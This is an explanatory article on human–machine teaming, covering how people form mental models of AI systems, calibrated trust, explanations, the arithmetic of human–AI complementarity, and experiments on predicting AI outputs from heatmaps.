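# Human–machine teaming: how people come to understand what AI systems do and what their outputs mean

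## What human–machine teaming is, and what there is to understand

Human–machine teaming is work in which people and computer systems share a task and depend on each other to finish it. The phrase also refers to the field that studies such work. The field took many of its questions from older research on military crews and industrial automation, and now also covers chatbots and software agents.

A person in such a team has to learn how the system generally behaves, including where it tends to go wrong. They also have to work out what each result means and whether anyone should act on it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people do both, and lawmakers have meanwhile written rules that assume people can.

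### What counts as a team

A useful starting point is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), in which a committee of US researchers reviewed the field with military uses in mind. The committee took over a definition from 2007: a human–AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. ("Human–machine team" means the same thing here.)

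In a human–machine team, the members must be interdependent, and the machine must have some autonomy in how it does its part. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not team members because they contribute nothing of their own to a shared effort. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and always concerns a particular action. For example, spacecraft hardware that enters "safe mode" when it detects a fault is highly autonomous in protecting itself but may have no autonomy in anything else.

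Within those limits, the arrangements differ a great deal. In one, a diagnostic program marks a spot on a breast scan as suspicious, and a doctor looks at the scan and the mark and decides whether to call the patient back. The doctor could do the whole job alone, but the program is meant to make it faster or more accurate.

An air-defence crew supervises an automated system that tracks objects on radar, classifies each one as friendly or hostile and, in some modes, fires unless the crew stops it. The crew often has only seconds to intervene. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The National Academies committee points out that the directive obliges designers to give trained operators an interface they can readily understand, but does not oblige anyone to control the weapon in real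 time.

Another example is a programmer working with a coding agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text. The programmer describes a feature. The agent plans the steps, edits files, runs the tests and changes its plan when they fail, and the programmer comes back to find changes in thirty files. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that the path of such work emerges along the way and is not fixed when the instruction is given. The programmer therefore also has to judge when to step in.

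Laboratory research has covered this range unevenly. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by who depended on whom, whether members could swap roles, who led, and how information flowed. Five types appeared at least three times.

| Type | How the members work | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | The AI advises, then one person decides | A person labels images after seeing the model's label | 18 |
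| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work at once | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator fly a reconnaissance mission | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI go back and forth, and neither can finish alone | A cooking game in which each partner controls only some of the steps | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job | Two players, one of them an AI, score goals in a video game | 4 |
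| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers | 3 |

The doctor with the diagnostic aid belongs in the top row. Hughes and Habli's sample is biased because they included only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, which leaves out much of the older work on automation, including most of what bears on air-defence crews. Even so, they draw a warning from it that applies to the whole field. We can learn little about a doctor who always makes the final decision from an experiment on sharing the lead with an AI in a video game, even though studies of both are published as research on human–AI teams.

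People usually build human–machine teams in the hope of complementarity, meaning that the team does better than either the human or the machine would alone. The National Academies committee thought this would happen only if people can understand and predict what the AI system does, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions using its outputs, and control it in time. These four conditions are the committee's own judgement, so they are best read as hypotheses.

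### Function and output

The committee's list separates predicting what a system will do from making good decisions based on what it provides, and the two require different knowledge. A system's *function* is what it does across cases: what information it uses, what it is good at and where it fails. An *output* is what it produces in one case, such as a score, label, answer, plan or action. A person can understand a system's function without understanding a particular output, or the reverse.

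Suppose the diagnostic aid marks 90% of the scans that show a cancer and 5% of those that do not, and does worse on dense tissue (the figures are invented). A doctor who has studied the test results knows this, and so understands the aid's function rather well. If 1,000 women are screened and ten have cancer, the aid will mark about nine of the ten and about fifty healthy women, so any given mark has roughly a 15% chance of being right. This is useful to know, because a doctor who had heard only the 90% figure might expect most marks to be right. But it does not tell the doctor which nine of the 59 marks are right. If she looks at a marked spot and cannot see what the aid responded to, she understands the system but still does not know what to make of its output.

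The reverse case is a doctor who is covering for a colleague and has never used the aid or seen figures on its performance. The aid marks a bright spot, which the doctor recognises as a metal clip from an earlier operation, and the doctor correctly dismisses the mark. This doctor has understood the output while knowing almost nothing about the function, and could not say how often the aid makes that mistake. The doctor also could not say how far to trust the aid when it leaves a scan unmarked, which is an output too but gives the doctor no mark to inspect.

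People can learn the function from experience with single outputs, but slowly. On the figures above, the aid misses one cancer in every thousand scans. A doctor would need to read many thousands of scans, and learn the true answer for each, before noticing a pattern in the cancers it misses.

Coding agents make both kinds of understanding harder. Lou and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what an agent does as it works, whether its output is well founded, and what governs its behaviour from one occasion to the next. The last concerns function. A supplier can change an agent's behaviour, sometimes without the user's knowledge, by updating the model, changing its hidden instructions or giving it new tools. What a programmer learned in spring about which jobs to delegate may be out of date by summer. Users of a diagnostic aid face the same problem when its maker changes the software, but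 the older systems that Lou and colleagues have in mind stayed the same until someone deliberately altered them.

### The basic vocabulary

Researchers call the programmer's picture a *mental model*: a person's internal picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it and to decide what to do. The programmer who hands routine tests to the agent but does the database changes by hand is acting on one. A good mental model includes the *error boundary*, the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. It need not include any engineering. A doctor can know that an aid fails on dense tissue without knowing how the software works, and an engineer can know how the software works without knowing that. (How such models form is a matter for the theories in the next section.)

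Designers mainly try to help through transparency and explanations. *Transparency* means making a system's workings, limits, state or intentions visible to its users. For example, an air-defence console can show which mode the system is in and whether it will fire on its own. An *explanation* is narrower and accompanies a particular output to show why the system produced it, such as a coloured patch over the part of the scan that most influenced the result. Explanations can mislead people. For example, language models give fluent reasons for their answers, and Lou and colleagues warn that coherence can hide weak grounding in evidence.

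*Reliance* is acting on an output. Overreliance is accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting outputs that are right. Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from reliance. For example, an operator who distrusts a radar classification may act on it anyway because there is no time to check. *Calibrated trust* matches the system's reliability on the case at hand, so it should vary from case to case. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic aid equally on every scan has not calibrated that trust, even if it matches the aid's average accuracy.

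Not all researchers agree that "trust" is the right word. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review by researchers in engineering and robotics, objects that engineers tend to reduce trust to reliability or risk, because these can be expressed as probabilities. Trust between people also involves vulnerability, and in a team with a machine only the person can be harmed. The objection is fair, though the narrower sense is enough for most experiments.

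*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. It is one of several causes of overreliance. If a doctor carefully studies an aid's false mark and is still misled by it, the doctor has over-relied on the aid but has not shown automation bias.

Finally, *human-centred AI* is the view that AI should be designed and governed around people's needs, rights and control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2022) describes systems that amplify and empower people instead of replacing them, and argues that more automation need not mean less human control. For example, a highly automated camera can set its own focus while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the setting. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, describes the view as asking how useful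 and interpretable a system is for its users before asking what it can do. Governments have since adopted the phrase and given it their own meanings.

### Tool or teammate?

Shneiderman is also the best-known critic of the word "teammate". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces the disagreement back to the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined the computer as something like a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 wanted an instrument to extend the human intellect.

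The National Academies committee defended calling a person and an AI system a team because the two can be interdependent and can do together what neither could do alone, which meets the definition of a team. The term also lets designers draw on decades of research into why some crews succeed. For example, the best military teams in training communicated clearly and took on extra tasks when someone needed help. And the more capable a machine becomes, the more coordination it needs. The committee conceded that the AI of 2022 fell well short of being an effective teammate, but thought it was a standard worth aiming for. It also denied that "teammate" implies "equal". Armed forces have long worked with animals, and after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked alongside human rescuers, though no one expected them to search as a person would.

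Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book on human-centred AI, replies that computers are too unlike people for the comparison to be safe. He says designers who have a human teammate in mind copy human habits and neglect what machines do better. He cites a rescue robot whose makers had it describe its video images in text messages, when the video itself would have given operators more information, faster. The comparison also leads users to expect too much. He quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who had studied people's social responses to machines: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." He also argues that computers are never liable or accountable, and that calling them teammates obscures the responsibility of the people who are. He prefers "supertools" and "tele-bots", his term for devices that a person controls from a distance, such as surgical robots.

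The comparison with a search dog addresses some of this. A dog can be part of a rescue team even though nobody would hold it responsible for missing a survivor, so a team member need not be a responsible party. The comparison is less useful for Shneiderman's worry about abilities. Few handlers think a dog can read a map, but a system that writes good English tends to lead people to assume all sorts of things about what else it can do.

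Experiments on whether the word changes behaviour have had mixed results so far. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes one in which people worked with either a human or an autonomous system, and the experimenters told them either to treat the partner as a teammate or to direct it like a tool. People told to treat the partner as a teammate sent more messages about the task, equally so with human and machine partners. But people sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to humans. They cooperated more without quite treating the machine as a person, which is roughly what the committee would hope for.

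A study of managers supports Shneiderman. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that managers checked a document less closely when the researchers attributed it to an AI team member called Alex-3 than when they attributed it to an unnamed AI tool. Monitoring fell by 16%, and the managers shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. The effect appeared among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their charts, so the label may have little effect without institutional backing.

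*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, who assigned more responsibility for a harmful mistake to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human, even when they imagined themselves in the role. This need not contradict the managers' study, because these studies compared an AI partner with a human partner, while the managers' study compared two names for an AI. A person may well bear more of the blame when working with an AI than with a human, and still bear less than before once the employer starts calling the AI a colleague.

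Designers and developers who use language models describe the same unease in interviews. One participant in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a user-experience researcher, said that once the model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Others welcomed the idea of the model as a teammate for brainstorming, where the results are provisional and a person clearly makes the final choice.

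A proposal from November 2026 separates three questions that the "tool or teammate" dispute combines: what a system can do, how people experience it, and what responsibilities it should have. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, by the German research centre RC Trust, describes the proposal, which comes from a conference paper by ten researchers. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, but the separation is useful. A coding agent may do work that a junior colleague used to do, and the programmer may describe using it as "pairing with" it. Neither fact settles who is responsible for the code, and an organisation can make the programmer responsible however working with the agent feels.

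The committee and Shneiderman hardly differ on responsibility, since both want a human in charge. They disagree about the effect of the word "teammate". The committee expects it to make designers attend to coordination, while Shneiderman expects it to give users a false picture of the machine.

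## Theories of how people form an understanding of a machine partner

Shneiderman worries that the word "teammate" gives users a false picture of the machine, which assumes that people have a picture of the machine and act on it. Psychologists have thought so for decades, and most theories of how people come to understand a machine build on this idea. The theories differ on what the picture has to contain and how people acquire it, and therefore on what would help people understand the machine.

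### Mental models

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird set out a theory of mental models in the early 1980s to explain how people reason in general. He held that people build a model of a situation that fits the statements they are given and read a conclusion off it, and that they seldom apply rules of logic. A careful reasoner then looks for another model that fits the statements but contradicts the conclusion. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives an example in which A is left of B, and B is right of C. Someone who pictures the order A, C, B will conclude that A is left of C. But the order C, A, B also fits, so the statements don't establish the order of A and C.

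People save effort by leaving things out of their models. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* describes a "principle of truth", by which people represent the possibilities in which a statement is true and neglect those in which it is false. This leads to predictable mistakes, as in a problem from *Reasoning about possibilities*. The problem states that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else a second statement is true. It adds that Jane is in fact kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is looking at the TV, but she may not be, because the second statement could be the true one.

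Psychologists established this with puzzles, and it may not apply to how people understand machines. If it does, a doctor who hears that an aid "marks cancers" will picture marks with cancers under them, and will not easily picture a mark on healthy tissue or a cancer with no mark. New users are then likely to rely too much on a system until someone shows them its failures.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied the idea of mental models to the things people operate. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) recounts his finding that users' models were full of gaps and shortcuts but mostly worked. For example, some people press a calculator's "clear" key several times when once would do. The habit takes almost no effort and always works, so they have no reason to drop it. Norman also distinguished the user's model from the designer's. The Interaction Design Foundation's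 *Mental models* explains that the designer cannot talk to the user directly and has to communicate through the "system image", meaning the product as the user meets it. With a system that has learned from data, the designer's own model may have large gaps too.

UC Irvine's *Mental models* calls a user's picture of how to use a system a functional model, and a picture of how it works a structural model. Functional models are good enough for everyday use, but structural models help when something breaks down. People rarely acquire structural models just by using the system. Kieras and Bovair, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, studied people learning to operate an unfamiliar panel of switches, knobs and lights. They concluded that knowing how the device works helps to the extent that users can easily infer the operating steps from that knowledge. By that standard,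 it helps a doctor to know that a diagnostic aid's makers trained it on scans from one brand of scanner, because the doctor can infer that scans from another brand need more care. Knowing how many layers its neural network has would not help the doctor work out how to use it.

Researchers also disagree about how mental models change. Some think they develop gradually, and faster in beginners, in which case experience and feedback should be enough to correct a bad model. Others think they change in spurts, and only when a new model is available to replace the old one. If so, a person could watch a system fail many times and learn little until someone offered a better account of the failures.

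Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, apply the idea to the error boundary, which separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. They treat the user's mental model as a guess at whether each output is right, based on the features of the case that the user can see. They expect people to guess better when few features define the boundary. For example, a system that fails on young patients with low blood pressure should be easier to learn than one that also fails on old patients with high blood pressure. The boundary should also be easier to learn when the system always fails on one side of it and never on the other, and when each case has few features to search through. A boundary can look random even when the system behaves quite regularly, if the user cannot see the feature that separates successes from failures. Bansal and colleagues' experiments broadly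 support these expectations.

### Shared mental models

Converse, Salas and Cannon-Bowers extended the idea of mental models to teams in 1993 to study team training. Each member has a model of the task and of who does what. When these models are similar, members can anticipate what the others will need and do, so the team coordinates better. Research on human teams has largely supported this.

In a human–machine team, each partner needs a model of the other. The programmer needs to know what the coding agent will do with a vague instruction, and the agent needs to know what the programmer wants to approve in person. If an agent has permission to edit a database and the programmer assumes it will ask first, their models differ, and the programmer will find out only after the agent has made a change. The theory therefore predicts that teams with matching models will outperform equally skilled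 teams without them. But matching models can both be wrong. If a programmer and an agent both wrongly believe that the tests cover a feature, they will coordinate smoothly but still ship any bug the tests missed.

Mental models are also hard to measure. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that researchers can find only what they think to ask about, and that asking may change the model. A user asked to rate how trustworthy an AI is may become more sceptical of it.

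### Situation awareness and transparency

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on now, whereas a mental model is long-term knowledge. Mica Endsley, who developed the idea of situation awareness largely from studies of air combat and military command, divided it into three levels. An air-defence operator *perceives* a track on the radar screen, *comprehends* that it is an airliner climbing after take-off, and *projects* that it will pass to the north. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who misses the track cannot identify the aircraft or predict its path. Uncertainty can arise at any level, from a faulty sensor, a doubtful classification or a poor forecast.

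Jessie Chen and colleagues turned these levels into a guide to what an AI agent's display should show. At level 1, the display shows what the agent is doing, including its goal and current plan. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that forecast is. If the scheme is right, people should use an agent better with each added level, at least until the display shows more than they can take in.

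The National Academies committee reports a test of this by Mercado and colleagues. When they added reasoning to the basic display, people's correct use of the agent's advice rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty, the third level, raised correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by another 14%, so in that study it mainly helped people catch the agent's mistakes. The committee warns that the displays in such studies vary widely, so it is not yet clear which information is most worth showing.

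An air-defence crew with seconds to act has no time to read an explanation. The committee expects explanations in such work to improve the crew's mental model for next time, while decisions in the moment depend on the display. Other researchers doubt that a busy crew can take in even the display and would put most of the effort into training and debriefing.

### Calibrated trust

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 theory of trust in automation explains how people can come to trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. In their account, people judge trustworthiness in three ways. *Analytic* trust comes from working out how a system reaches its conclusions, which takes time and may be too difficult for the user. *Analogic* trust comes from matching a system to a familiar pattern. For example, people may trust a system that sounds like a pilot as they would trust a pilot,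 regardless of how good its advice is. *Affective* trust is emotional and grows when dealing with the system feels safe and rewarding.

Only the analytic way requires people to understand the system's reasoning. A well-phrased explanation can therefore raise trust even if it contains nothing useful, and the committee cites studies where this happened. Language models are a strong test of the theory because they can produce the vocabulary and tone of almost any profession.

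Lee and See also described the *resolution* of trust, meaning how finely it tracks a system's abilities. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic aid equally on every scan, that trust has poor resolution, because it is too low for most scans and too high for the ones where checking matters most.

### What people want from an explanation

MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained its conclusions by printing the chain of rules behind them. This helped users follow its reasoning, but critics came to think that such traces did not give people what they want from an explanation. Some researchers call long-winded explanations of this kind "soliloquies".

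Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on philosophy and psychology to describe how people explain things to each other. Their explanations are *contrastive*, in that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. They are *selective*, because an event has many causes and a good explainer picks the one or two that matter to the listener. They are also *social*, part of a conversation in which the explainer considers what the listener already believes. A doctor who asks why an aid marked one bright spot may want to know why it did not mark a similar spot nearby, which a heat map of the marked spot does not explain.

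Mental-model theory suggests why contrasts are useful. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* describes how people answer a "what if" question by comparing two mental models, one of the actual case and one with a small change. An explanation that supplies the relevant contrast saves people part of this work. Miller's account therefore implies that short answers to the user's actual question will improve understanding more than complete traces do. But the designer has to choose what to leave out of the explanation, and may omit information that would have revealed a mistake.

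### Complementarity defined

All these theories describe ways to improve a person's understanding. Whether the team then makes better decisions is a separate question, and it has a precise form. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, give each decision a "loss", which can be as simple as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. If L(human), L(AI) and L(team) are the average losses of each, the team achieves complementarity when

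L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)).

According to *Collective intelligence in teams*, research on human groups uses *strong synergy* to mean that a team outperforms its best member, and *weak synergy* to mean that it outperforms only its average member. When the AI is better than the person, outperforming the unaided person is too easy a test for the team. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the person could pass this test by accepting everything the AI recommends, and there would then be little reason to involve the person, apart from law and ethics.

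Hemmer and colleagues use an example of 25 cases to show how much a team could gain. The AI alone gets 13 wrong and the human alone gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. A team that used the correct answer whenever either member had it would make five errors, eight fewer than the AI. To get the last five right, the members would have to reach an answer that neither had alone. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no tumour might together work out that it is benign. If the team makes nine errors, it has achieved four of the 13 possible improvements over the AI alone, or 31%.

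The gains have two sources. First, people and AI can have different information. A radiologist can talk to the patient, while a driver-assistance system can use laser measurements that the driver never sees. Second, they can have different abilities even when they have the same information. People can learn from a handful of examples, while AI can detect variations in an image too small for people to notice.

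People gain less from an AI's advice when they already have most of the information behind it, and they may not realise this. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, separate what an AI adds to a person's knowledge from the distortion caused by how the person uses the AI. They model people who treat the AI's advice as independent evidence even when the person and the AI drew on the same facts. For example, a doctor who sees a suspicious shadow may feel doubly sure when the AI has marked it too, though the shadow may have led both to the same error.

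*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that complementarity is difficult to use in practice because it can be measured only after the fact. A doctor making a decision about a patient cannot check whether the team is achieving it, and so needs another way to judge when to overrule the aid.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and its ten errors all fall among 20 cases of a type that a person can recognise. Working alone, the person is right on 75 of the 100, including 16 of those 20. Overriding the AI means replacing its answer with the person's own.

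| What the person does | AI's answers kept | Person's answers used | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 right of 100 | none | 90 |
| Overrides 20 cases at random | 72 right of 80 | 15 right of 20 | 87 |
| Overrides the 20 recognisable cases | 80 right of 80 | 16 right of 20 | 96 |
| Overrides half of the recognisable cases | 85 right of 90 | 8 right of 10 | 93 |
| Overrides the recognisable cases and 20 others | 60 right of 60 | about 31 right of 40 | about 91 |

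In the second and third rows, the same person overrides the same number of cases. The difference of nine right answers comes entirely from knowing which cases to override. Someone who knew only that the AI was right 90% of the time could do no better than accept every answer.

The last two rows show the results when the person's idea of the error boundary is slightly wrong, assuming that the half in question contains half the errors and that the 20 extra cases are typical of the rest. With these numbers, it is better to override too little than too much. A person whose idea is too narrow still gets half of the possible gain, while one whose idea is too broad loses nearly all of it, because the AI was always right on the extra cases.

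Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person overall, and the team keeps any answer on which the two agree. The team is then more accurate than either member exactly when the person's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. In the example, overriding the recognisable cases corrects between six and ten errors and introduces between zero and four, depending on which four the person gets wrong, and the net gain is always six. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for a case where the person is right to overrule. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The danger is that people treat too many cases as broken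 legs.

If the ten errors have no recognisable pattern, each override replaces an answer that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 75% of the time. Twenty overrides then lose three right answers on average, so the best policy is to accept everything and score 90. More experience will not help, because there is no pattern to learn. The person can still help by judging single outputs when the case itself provides evidence, as when the doctor recognised a metal clip under a mark. If the errors do follow a pattern, but in a feature the person cannot see, showing them that feature may be enough to restore the gain.

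Confidence scores cannot safely replace knowledge of the error boundary. Suppose the person and the AI each give a probability, and a fixed rule, such as following whoever is surer, turns the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that unless the rule essentially always follows the same member, it does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two. This holds even if both are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, exactly 80% of the cases to which either gives a probability of 80% turn out positive.

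The reason is that a member's confidence can be accurate on average but misleading in the cases where the person and the AI disagree. For example, a person who is 95% sure about each of 100 cases may be right on 95 of them, but if the AI disagrees only on the other five, the person is wrong every time they disagree. The proof allows one exception, for a member who is completely certain, which suggests a cautious arrangement in which one member decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. Otherwise the team needs a further guarantee, such as independent errors or data on which cases one member gets wrong and the other gets right.

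### Dividing attention, memory and reasoning

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, propose a way to organise a team so that it benefits from its members' differences. They start from research on collective intelligence, which treats a group as something that must attend, remember and reason, and they ask which members should do each of these.

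For attention, the AI watches large streams of data without tiring and flags what looks urgent, while people deal with ambiguous and new situations, at the risk that they stop watching. For memory, Gonzalez and colleagues use the idea of *transactive memory*, a group's knowledge of who knows what. An AI can store past decisions and point to the colleague who handled a similar case, while people check that its records are accurate and current, and supply unwritten know-how. For reasoning, the AI tracks stated goals, points out inconsistencies and suggests alternatives, and people weigh values against each other and take responsibility for the result.

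A fourth element, meta-coordination, coordinates the other three by setting rules for who may decide what and when a case goes to someone more senior. People design these rules, and the AI applies them consistently and keeps records. In the paper's example of a bank, an AI scores loan applications, and loan officers decide the borderline ones and explain the decisions to customers.

Gonzalez and colleagues expect the largest gains on complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors, such as medical diagnosis. They expect AI alone to do well on highly structured tasks. They also expect teams to do better when people question the AI's outputs than when they accept them passively. These expectations are testable, but much of the framework is closer to a checklist than a testable theory, because one can nearly always blame a team's poor performance afterwards on poorly calibrated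 trust or unclear roles.

By the arithmetic above, sending the bank's borderline applications to loan officers helps if those are the ones the AI gets wrong and the officers get right. But the paper lists "overconfident failures" among AI's weaknesses, and an application that the AI scores wrongly with great confidence will never reach an officer.

### Do theories of human teams apply to machines?

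Some of these ideas come from studies of human teams and may not apply to teams that include AI. We predict a colleague's mistakes partly by imagining ourselves in their place, and we expect someone who can do hard cases to manage easy ones. An AI system can fail on an easy case after solving a hard one. It may also have no useful representation of the person it works with, and its supplier can change its behaviour overnight. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* accepts that such teams need separate study, and finds that the lack of good ways to measure shared models between people and AI is slowing progress in the field.

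The objection is more serious for shared mental models, Miller's account of explanation, and the parts of Gonzalez and colleagues' framework that come from research on human groups. It is less serious for the work of Norman, Endsley, and Lee and See, who developed their ideas largely by studying people who operate machines, and for the arithmetic of complementarity, which holds for any two decision-makers.

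Gonzalez and colleagues reply that "teaming" refers to the process of working together and does not imply that the AI has human-like agency. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, adds that human–AI teams work better when they use the differences between people and AI than when they try to reproduce human teamwork. This is a good reply, though it changes the theory of shared mental models somewhat. The person and the machine need accurate expectations of each other, but they do not need to think alike, since neither could correct the other if they made all the same errors.

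Part of Miller's account still applies when an AI system gives the explanation, because the listener is still a person and should find much the same things helpful. But people also tend to assume that a speaker has some knowledge of their own reasons, and an AI system can produce a contrastive, selective and conversational explanation that does not match how it reached its output.

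## Experiments on predicting what an AI system will do

If people act on a mental model of an AI system, someone whose mental model is accurate should be able to predict what the system will do next. Researchers can test this by showing a person a new case, asking what the system will output, and comparing the answer with the actual output. The person can predict an output without agreeing with it. For example, a doctor who expects a diagnostic aid to mark a metal clip by mistake understands something about the aid.

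### Ways to measure understanding

Prediction tests are one of several ways to study how people understand an AI system. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) describe others in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop outline. Researchers can interview people, give them written questions, or ask them to think aloud while using the system. They can also ask people to explain the system back as if teaching it ("teach-back"), or to rate statements such as "I understand how the model works". Some researchers have asked people to draw a voice assistant's surroundings, or to sort cards that name a car's driver-assistance functions.

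A rating records how well people feel they understand an AI system, and an interview captures only what they can put into words. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a project's ".gitignore", a list of files for version-control software to ignore. This mistake may lead the programmer to send confidential data to the agent's supplier. The programmer could give their own understanding the highest rating and still hold this belief. A prediction test would reveal the mistake only if the researcher thought to ask about those files.

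Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of what people think AI systems do. Some evaluated people's understanding of one system. Others collected everyday theories about a whole class of systems, for which there may be no single right answer. Researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models, which makes results hard to compare. If drivers seem to understand their cars better than doctors understand their diagnostic aids, that may be because car researchers and medical researchers ask different questions.

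Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct mental model. In *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh describe a study of a word-guessing game by Gero and colleagues, who argued that researchers should compare a player's model with how the AI behaves in practice, which its design and training do not always reveal. A player who says "it never gets film titles" may be right even if the program contains nothing about films.

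In a *forward simulation* test, a person sees a case, usually with an explanation, and predicts the system's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes this from *counterfactual simulation*, in which the person sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts what the system would do if the case were slightly different. For example, a loan officer who has read why a system refused an applicant might have to predict whether it would still refuse if the applicant earned more.

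Few researchers who invent explanation methods test them with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had done one. The other 125 included papers whose authors considered their method explainable by design and so saw no need to test it.

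The true share is probably higher, because the search used phrases such as "human experiment", "user feedback" and "end-user interview" but left out "user study", a common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated a method with users. By either estimate, most methods are not tested with users, and some of the tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many relied on little more than the question "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

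### Predicting from good and bad heatmaps

Without human tests, researchers usually judge an explanation by computing how faithfully it reflects what the model did. They assume that a more faithful explanation will help people more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption on 200 people with university degrees, whom they recruited online. (Theirs is a "user study", and the search by Suh and colleagues would have missed it.)

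Each participant saw a jagged line on an unlabeled chart and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. There was no real AI. The researchers had generated each line from random steps, then added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a stretch covering 15% of its length. The random steps also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

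A heatmap, a band of colour over the chart, was meant to show which part of the chart the AI had used. It did not show whether that part contained a peak or a valley, or which of these meant class A. The participant had to work that out from the line under the colour.

One group saw the heatmap in the right place. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch, without otherwise changing how it looked. Everyone practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without being told the answers. Each class made up half of the lines, so guessing would average .50.

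| Heatmap correct | People | Average share of test lines predicted correctly | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People did clearly worse at 70% than at 85%, but hardly any worse at 55%. Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of two or more correct answers in 20 between 70% and 55%. They interpret this as a threshold effect, in which people can cope with a slightly wrong heatmap, but past some point it stops being useful and making it worse changes little. The second drop was small partly because a group that scores .544 is already close to guessing, so its score has little room to fall.

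The experiment shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 70% and 100%. The 85% group scored .066 lower than the 100% group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017. Two competing explanation methods could easily differ by that much, so designers might make heatmaps more faithful without knowing whether users will benefit.

Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, a score someone guessing would reach about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps therefore mainly reduced how many people worked the task out at all.

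After the test, the researchers asked everyone what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct heatmaps, only 12 described the right rule. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern.

There are several possible reasons. Some people may have learned to match the shape under the colour with a class without putting the rule into words. Others may have learned how to use the heatmap without learning what the AI did. The researchers also had to classify short written answers, which is imprecise. Two coders working separately agreed on 173 of the 200 answers before they discussed the rest.

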